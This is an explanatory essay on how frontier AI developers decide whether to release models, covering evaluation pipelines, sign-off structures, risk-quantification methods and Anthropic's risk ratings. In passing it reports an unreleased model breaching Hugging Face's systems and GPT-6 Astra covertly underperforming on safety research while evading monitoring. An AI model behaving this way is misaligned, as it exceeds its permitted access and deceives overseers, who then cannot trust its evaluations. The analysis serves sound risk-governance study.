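# How decision makers respond to estimates of dangerous AI capabilities before a model is released

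## What a release decision is and who makes it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Testers check, for instance, whether a model can help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended computer network on its own. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to release the model, usually without conclusive results. A model may answer hard written questions about laboratory work and still be little help to someone doing that work, and a model that fails a test today may pass it next month with better supporting software.

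*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats the release decision as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions people get to use a system. A company can release the system only to a small group of security experts, release it with some requests blocked, or ask its testers for more evidence. The large developers each have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks are also the main public source on who is supposed to decide, but an outsider can learn very little from them about how that person judged the evidence.

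### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the usual sequence. The developer first trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Testing starts before training ends and continues afterward. OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can repeat for every new model, and it sets a score for each test in advance. A model that reaches the score may have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Specialists wrote the biological tests, which cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release and include topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

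Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better way to draw out the ability after launch. If the automated tests leave doubt, slower work follows: experts try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators run their own tests, or scientists set up a laboratory study. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also provides for uplift studies, in which one group attempts a dangerous task with the model and a control group attempts it with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The uplift is how much more people achieve with the model than without it.

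At OpenAI, staff then compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. A model that has crossed the threshold needs safeguards before launch. OpenAI may train it to refuse dangerous requests, run software that detects and blocks them, or limit who gets an account. In a second document, the Safeguards Report, staff list the safeguards against each plausible route to severe harm, describe how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. The committee then recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. It sends its advice to the chief executive or a delegate for approval.

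When a developer launches a model, it also publishes a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards to the public. These documents can be long. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Developers sometimes have to act before testing is finished. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. While testing continued, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's managers therefore had to respond twice, first to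 the possibility that Astra met the threshold and then to the finding that it did.

### What a developer can take back

"Release" covers several quite different acts, and a mistake costs more in some of them than in others.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Access, but nothing that the model has already done |
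| Restricted release | Selected outsiders, such as vetted security experts | Access, user by user |
| Service | The public, through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay with the developer | Access for everyone, but not the answers users already have |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Nothing, once others have copied them |

Using a model inside the company calls for a decision of its own, separate from the decision to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI could stop the model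 afterwards but could not undo the breach, so it has good reason to apply safeguards before external deployment. Yet outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public launches, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, even though the most advanced systems often run inside the company first.

A restricted release delays wider access, sometimes only briefly. Google first gave Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Argon had been widely available for two weeks when Google announced a stronger successor later in October. Meta has another variant, a "controlled deployment" to a small percentage of ordinary users before the full launch, which limits how many people have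 the model but doesn't vet them.

A developer can withdraw a service even after the public has it. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two publicly released Claude models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that the stakes of misuse are relatively low because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and the developer can then shut the model off. That seems right for fraud or routine hacking, where early cases leave traces. The argument is weaker for harms that may occur without smaller incidents first, such as a biological attack, because closing the attacker's account afterward would do little good.

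A developer cannot shut off a model once its weights are public. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, for example to remove its refusals, so Meta tests candidates for open release against adversaries able to do that. If OpenAI publishes the weights of a model already in service, the earlier reports may become out of date and the model may have to go through the process again.

### Estimates of capability and of risk

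The person who approves a release works from estimates, and it is easy to confuse an estimate of a hazard with an estimate of harm. For a couple planning an outdoor wedding, a 30% chance of rain describes the hazard, while a 5% chance that the guests get soaked describes the harm. The chance of harm depends as much on the tent as on the weather.

A capability estimate is a statement of how likely it is that a model can do, or help someone do, a specified dangerous thing. A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a specified harm is, and how large, once the company has released the model with its safeguards. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may carry less risk than a somewhat weaker model with open weights, because users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model.

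Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about ten of them, she is well calibrated. No single day can show this, wet or dry. Weather forecasters get a new result every morning. AI developers have far fewer releases to look back on, and the harms that worry them most are ones they hope never to count, so nobody can check their risk estimates in the same way. (This is reasoning from how calibration works; it does not come from a study of the developers' record.)

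The frameworks don't usually express an estimate as a percentage either. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, OpenAI commits to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for several kinds of risk, but it sorts models into numbered tiers that describe what a model can do. Meta uses three labels: critical, high, and moderate or lower. OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra. It has cautiously treated models in that position as if they had crossed the threshold, but the phrase gives an executive little information about how likely that is. One reader could reasonably take it to mean a 2% chance and another a 60% chance.

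The distinction between absolute and marginal risk affects who has to approve a release. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model after safeguards, and marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Estimates of added risk depend heavily on what the new model is compared with. The control group in a Meta uplift study can already use existing AI models, whereas OpenAI measures the help a novice gets towards a biological weapon against the tools of 2021. A new model that is only slightly better than its rivals could therefore show a large effect in OpenAI's comparison and almost none in Meta's.

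### Who signs off

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, staff experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic document that judges the overall risk of the company's models and explains why it is going ahead. They collect criticism from colleagues and usually from outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors to the board, receive the decision afterwards.

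The exception concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. If an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Two details weaken this check somewhat. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and not with each model, so the vote may fall well before or after a particular launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk has played a major role. If so, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits also has a say in when it applies.

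OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These rules date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal. In its November account of the process, OpenAI still refers to the same group and committee, but writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Under the 2025 text, the group assessed every release within the framework's scope. The new wording could reflect a change in the process or just imprecise drafting.

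Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Products that use the models go through separate reviews. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the company's framework requires a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities, and "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the April 2026 version's new section on governance thin and too dependent on internal judgement. That criticism is fair when applied to the phrase "an appropriate corporate governance body", because outsiders cannot tell from it whose judgement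 to examine.

Meta, by contrast, names two decision makers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer. They first assign a risk label to the model without safeguards. After staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, one of the same two officers judges whether the company has dealt with the danger, then asks for more tests, demands more safeguards or approves the release. It is unclear whether the director can approve a release alone, because the framework elsewhere makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval.

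All four companies approve their own releases, and the public sees mostly the outcome. Suppose an executive reads that testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and the model launches a month later. She may have acted on the estimate, either by funding safeguards that reduced the risk or by openly accepting the risk for the sake of the benefits. She may have disputed it because she had grounds to think the tests overstated what the model can do. Or she may have discounted it, which means acting as if the risk were smaller than the estimate says, without evidence that the estimate is too high. The launch alone does not show an outsider which of these she did. Published reasons help a little. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but in both cases the company that made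 the decision also writes the explanation.

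## How test results become probabilities, and how far to trust them

An executive who thinks an estimate is too high may have good reasons. To judge whether she does or is merely discounting the estimate, an outsider has to know how it was produced and how much evidence supports it. Developers' tests mostly produce a score or a label. Some researchers have tried to convert these scores into probabilities of harm, starting with cyberattacks because there are many past incidents to count.

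Most such calculations multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success would cause. Suppose twenty groups each attempt a certain attack once a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If a new AI model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, expected successes rise to 0.06 a year, or about one every seventeen years, and the model accounts for 0.04 of that. If each success causes $1 billion in damage, expected damage rises from $20 million to $60 million a year.

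Nobody knows the inputs this exactly. Suppose there could be anywhere from 6 to 60 groups, and the chance of success with the model could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the two low values gives 0.006 successful attacks a year, and multiplying the two high values gives 0.6. A tenfold range in each input therefore produces a hundredfold range in the result, from one successful attack in 167 years to more than one every two years. An executive could reasonably release the model if the low estimate were right and refuse if the high one were.

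The product reaches the ends of the hundredfold range only if both inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. In that case, if each tenfold range covers 90% of the possibilities, with values spread evenly around the middle on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 26-fold (10 to the power of √2). But the errors are probably related, because more criminals will try an attack that tends to work.

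### Six steps from a benchmark to a damage estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of arithmetic into a procedure. The procedure starts from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, and ends with a range for yearly damage in dollars. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
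|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and methods; records of past attacks | A short list of representative attacks |
| 2. Break each scenario down | Knowledge of how such an attack unfolds | A set of factors to estimate |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Incident reports, historical rates, an expert's review | A baseline value for each factor |
| 4. Choose indicators | Published benchmarks | A benchmark matched to each factor |
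| 5. Estimate the uplift | Experts' answers about a hypothetical AI model of a given ability | A value for each factor at each level of ability |
| 6. Combine the estimates | All the values, with their uncertainty | A distribution of yearly damage |

The team tried the procedure on nine scenarios, described in the companion report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The one with the most human input is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which a mid-level criminal group breaks in, steals and encrypts the company's files, and demands money.

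The team breaks this attack into four main factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For the chance of success it goes into more detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that hackers use. The criminals have to get into the network, move around in it, encrypt the files and so on, and the attack fails if any stage fails. The probabilities of the stages therefore multiply. Five stages with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 33%. If an AI model lifts each stage to 90%, the overall chance becomes 59%, so modest help at every stage can nearly double the number of successful attacks. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

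The baseline comes mostly from incident records and published statistics, and an expert then reviews it. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

The team chose two benchmarks for its indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests the ability to trick an employee over email, which several of the scenarios depend on.

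The fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists when data are lacking. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They answered questions of this form: if a certain puzzle is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to get through this stage of the attack? For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The group then discussed the results, and everyone answered again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of model ability.

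A computer then combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, it picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. These results can support a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion", which a company could compare with a limit it had set beforehand.

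### What the nine scenarios showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. A model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The nine human experts behind these results worked only on the ransomware scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were close to the humans', with an average difference of at most 6%, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human estimates of added damage were in places more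 than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated damage was lower when attackers used AI. The simulated specialists argued that current tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But at least part of the drop comes from the method, because the specialists also gave narrower ranges than the baseline and left out some of the very costly outcomes. That lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to the attack.

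The human experts had lapses too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the more capable models, which a developer would most want to know about.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That seems right, but the exercise is still useful in two ways that a label such as "high" is not. A company could see which stage of an attack contributes most to the added damage and put its safeguards there, or see which disagreement between experts matters most and pay for a test that would settle it.

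Some weaknesses would remain even with better experts. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage but not variation from year to year, so the method probably underestimates total losses when a few enormous attacks cause most of them. It also treats the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although profitable attacks attract imitators and heavy losses push companies to improve their defences.

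An alternative to the chain of factors is to ask experts directly how much damage a model would cause. They could then account for imitators, better defences and routes to harm that nobody had written down. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, but that the answers may not combine into a realistic scenario. It would be useful to do both, since a large gap between the results would suggest that the chain omits something important.

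An estimate covers only the disasters that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem in estimating catastrophic risk from AI, and borrows a remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme gives insurers a detailed story about a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the insurers have to work out what they would lose. The paper proposes that one group regularly write such stories about AI and that a separate group of insurance underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them. Besides filling gaps, this could calm some fears, because a vague worry may look much less likely once someone has to spell out each event it would require. It would not show how many disasters are still missing.

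### A network that staff can update

Damage estimates go out of date as models and attackers change. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, therefore proposes that developers keep a Bayesian network and revise it as evidence comes in. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box, or node, stands for something uncertain, and each arrow shows that one thing influences another. Each box has a set of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. The SaferAI team also uses a Bayesian network to combine its factors, but it estimates what AI adds to the baseline only from benchmark results and what human or simulated experts infer from them.

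The Berkeley proposal uses a wider mix of evidence: benchmark scores, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model, reports of real attacks, and expert opinion. An expert's opinion can count as a number of observations, more if the expert is more confident, so that real data gradually outweigh it. The result is a probability for each state of a final node, for example "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

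The group sketches an example network for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. Its nodes include how credible the messages are, how well the AI model writes, who the attacker is, what share of messages the defences catch, and how quickly the defenders adapt.

An example with invented numbers shows how a test result changes a probability. Before testing, staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write messages as well as an expert fraudster. A model with this ability passes their test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time. The new model passes. Out of 100 models with the same 20% starting chance, 16 would have the ability and pass (80% of 20), and 8 would pass without having it (10% of 80). The chance that this model has the ability is therefore 16 out of 24, or 67%. If a fraud campaign succeeds 6% of the time with expert-level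 messages and 2% of the time otherwise, the estimated success rate of a campaign using this model rises from 2.8% to 4.7%.

Staff can also run the network backwards, from a successful attack to its likely causes, or change one node at a time to see which matters most. For a release decision, this could be more useful than the final probability. If better detection of fake messages lowers the risk far more than an extra refusal in the model does, the company can ask for better detection before launch.

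Jackson and colleagues point out that the boxes are hard to fill because data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security firms may exaggerate threats in their reports because they sell protection. They suggest several ways to validate a network. The most demanding is to give it only older data and see whether it predicts later incidents, such as a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. Passing this test would still not settle what "intolerable" means, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics.

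### Keeping score

The Brier score is a simple way to check how good the probabilities in ordinary forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose ten events could happen, and one does. A forecaster who gave each of them a 10% chance gets a Brier score of (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. Another who said 50% every time gets 0.25, which is worse. A third who said 1% every time gets 0.098, almost as good as the first forecaster's score, even though the first was exactly right and the third was ten times too low.

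The score is nearly useless for rare events. If one person puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, their scores after ten years without a catastrophe will be 0.0001 and practically 0. Any difference in how well they forecast elections or the weather would outweigh the gap between those scores.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect a forecaster who overstates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. The 1% floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and the expected penalty for each of those is around one ten-thousandth.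 Averaged over all forecasts, the penalty is about a millionth, while luck moves a single score by around 0.3. The logarithmic score, another common method, punishes confident mistakes more heavily but would still need about a hundred million forecasts.

So nobody can directly check whether an estimate of a rare catastrophe is calibrated. They can check some of its inputs, such as how many ransomware groups there are, how soon a model passes a certain test, or how much a model helps people in an experiment. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions about such experiments before the results are in. If the predictions turn out to be accurate, that would be a reason to trust predictions about people in laboratories, but it would give much less reason to trust estimates of whether a terrorist group will try an attack at all.

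### Biological weapons: a forecast and an experiment

Researchers have few past biological weapons attacks to learn from, so they must rely more on experts. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

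The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to about 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse.

We will not soon learn from experience which of these figures is right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a century without such an epidemic is 74%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 22%. A century without one would therefore favour the lower figure by only about three to one.

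One part of the forecast could soon be checked. Most of the experts thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so in April 2025, before the institute published the survey. The error was large, even though capability estimates are supposed to be the easier kind to get right.

It is less clear whether a decision maker should now move from 0.3% to 1.5%, even if the experts' condition has been met. The experts may have pictured a model that far off as having many other abilities, including ones the test doesn't measure. Had they known that a model would pass so soon, some might have concluded that the test was easier than it looked and given a lower figure. The ratios between the estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. If an expert overestimates the threat from terrorists, all three estimates will be too high,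 but the finding that safeguards remove most of the added risk may still hold.

An experiment can test one link in this chain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models. Participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

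This is evidence against the most alarming reading of the written tests. If mid-2025 models could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist, many more than one in twenty would have finished. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. By a rough calculation using the usual 5% significance level, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about 70% of the time. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

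The trial's results also do not carry over to people with training, who may need help with only one difficult step, or to the much stronger models of late 2026. An executive who cited the trial to support releasing a new model would need an argument that its results still apply.

### When a test misses what a model can do

The novice trial suggests that written tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, which is more worrying because it can lead decision makers to release a dangerous model.

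*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all dangerous abilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and uses the most dangerous ability found in tests as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. This estimate is a lower bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on how sensitive the tests are at each level of danger.

Suppose the threshold for action is a danger level of 5, and a model's actual level is 10. If the tests have a constant detection rate *k* per unit of danger, the chance that they never detect the crossing is *e* to the power of −5*k*, because the model is five units above the threshold. At a rate of 0.5, that chance is about 8%. If testers have prepared few tests for the most dangerous abilities, and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%. It can exceed 80% if the threshold itself lies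 in the thinly tested region.

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of any company's tests. The setup also rules out false alarms, so the results can only show tests underestimating danger. Bova and colleagues still conclude that testers need sensitive tests above the threshold as well as below it, a lesson that doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company that stops writing harder tests once it has covered its threshold may not notice when a model has gone well past it.

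Sensitivity also determines how reassuring a failed test is. In the phishing example, a capable model passed 80% of the time. If the new model had failed, the chance that it could write like an expert would have dropped from 20% to 5%. If a capable model passed only 40% of the time, the same failure would have lowered that chance only to 14%. Better supporting software or more attempts can make a capable model more likely to pass, but developers have limited time for testing before a launch.

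Estimating probabilities from test results assumes that the model did its best on the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable work for other purposes, and had not disclosed this. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance, and the company could not identify the exact cause. The finding concerns research tasks, not tests for dangerous capabilities, so it does not mean that Astra's scores on those tests were too low. But it makes low scores less reassuring, because testers can no longer assume that a model that fails a task tried to complete it, or that they would notice if it hadn't.

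If a benchmark result is too low, whether because testers didn't try hard enough or because the model held back, every scenario estimate that uses it will also be too low, and averaging across scenarios won't correct the error. Murray and colleagues have not yet included the chance of such a failure in their calculations, but they expect it would outweigh every other uncertainty in them.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

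Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments, at least, should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic. She could point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She could derive it from a well-tested theory, as physicists do for asteroids when they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and the institutions around it will develop. Or she could rely on her own judgement and offer her track record as evidence, but for the reasons above, a track record is almost no evidence of how well she forecasts rare events.

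Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how much the judgements differ. In a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures are too high overall, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also make high estimates safer, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score if it happens.

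Their concern is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a better justification than a 3% probability guessed by a group of forecasters.

People who defend forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that readers will interpret in different ways and that nobody can score. A reader commenting under the essay raises a related objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if it is so uncertain. This seems to me the weakest point in their case. Deep uncertainty is as much a reason to distrust the assumption that things will be fine as it is to distrust a forecast of 10%. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it provides no information about how large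 the risk is.

Defenders of numerical estimates also see value in the process of producing them. Two people who put a risk at 10% and at one in a million may still agree on which events would change their minds, and a decision maker can then watch for those events. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain figures, because experts can then find the exact step where they disagree.

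Narayanan and Kapoor limit their criticism to extinction and to public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. They also support forecasting specific milestones in AI progress. The institute's experts forecast such milestones badly, but their errors were clear within months, and they can adjust. Among estimates made before a model release, the criticism applies least to those of cyberattacks, which can be compared with real attacks. It applies more to estimates of engineered epidemics, and most to estimates of humans losing control of AI. A company that prints all three as percentages in the same table would mislead readers about how much it knows about each.

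*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to show that difference. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence *for* a star amounts to 1/6. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so a star is possible on the other four, or 4/6.

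Lohn calls the 1/6 "belief" and the 4/6 "plausibility". Belief measures how much the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility measures how much the evidence allows for it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. Once you have seen all six sides, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

A single probability can hide how much is unknown. Suppose two experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. One has strong evidence on both sides, 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance. The other has almost no evidence, 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and is ignorant about the remaining 0.996. Plausibility, which is the evidence for a catastrophe plus the ignorance, is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second, who can therefore hardly exclude anything. An executive might respond to the first expert by deciding whether the benefits are worth a one-in-four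 risk, and to the second by paying for more tests before deciding.

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is a statement about plausibility and leaves belief open. Lohn suggests that decision makers ask for both: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers will still rest on judgement, and two experts may split their uncertainty quite differently. The executive will also still have to decide how much ignorance is too much to launch with. But she could at least see whether she is looking at a measured risk or at possibilities that nobody has examined.

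## What the reports tell the people who decide

Developers seldom give a probability of harm when they report on a model to their executives and the public. They usually rate the risk with a word such as "low" or state whether the model has reached a threshold. Anthropic publishes its overall risk ratings with the arguments for them, so critics can examine its reasoning more closely than if it published only test results.

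### Two kinds of document

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how a system card differs from a Risk Report.

| | System card | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
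| When it appears | With each major model release | Every three to six months |
| What it covers | One new model | All the company's models, including those only its staff use |
| Main content | Test results and the model's behaviour | How abilities, threats and safeguards fit together |
| Conclusion | Whether the model crosses a threshold, and whether it changes the latest risk assessment | The overall level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it |

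Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It can do this in a system card, without waiting for the next Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model affects the conclusions of the last Risk Report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's current policy. It has a chapter on each of four dangers: sabotage by an AI model, automated research that speeds up technical progress too much, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones. In each chapter, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, and then rates the risk. It discusses both marginal and absolute risk, but uses "absolute" to mean the risk if every developer had models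 and practices like its own. This differs from the total risk from one company's model, so an executive could not compare the two directly.

The report has no chapter on cyberattacks, although past incidents provide more data on them than on any other danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found the same omission in the August edition odd, but accepted that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The June system card contains many cyber test results, so an executive learns a lot about what the model can do to a computer network but gets no rating of the resulting risk.

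### Ratings without numbers

When Anthropic (2026) announced its current policy, it described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings in them are words rather than numbers.

| Danger | February Risk Report | June system card | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned actions | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Low |
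| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not reached | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but still not negligible | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty | No change reported |

The August column is based on rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, which reports that two of the four ratings rose, neither above "low". The blog lists automated research as staying at "low", although Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February. Either this rating also rose, or the blogger, an attentive reader, confused the two labels.

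Anthropic itself doesn't always distinguish "low" from "very low". In the June card, it called the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible" and referred to its latest Risk Report for the reasons, but that report rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The February report also summed up all four dangers as "low", including the three it had just rated "very low". So "low" is sometimes a specific rating and sometimes a general term for the bottom of the scale. As thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

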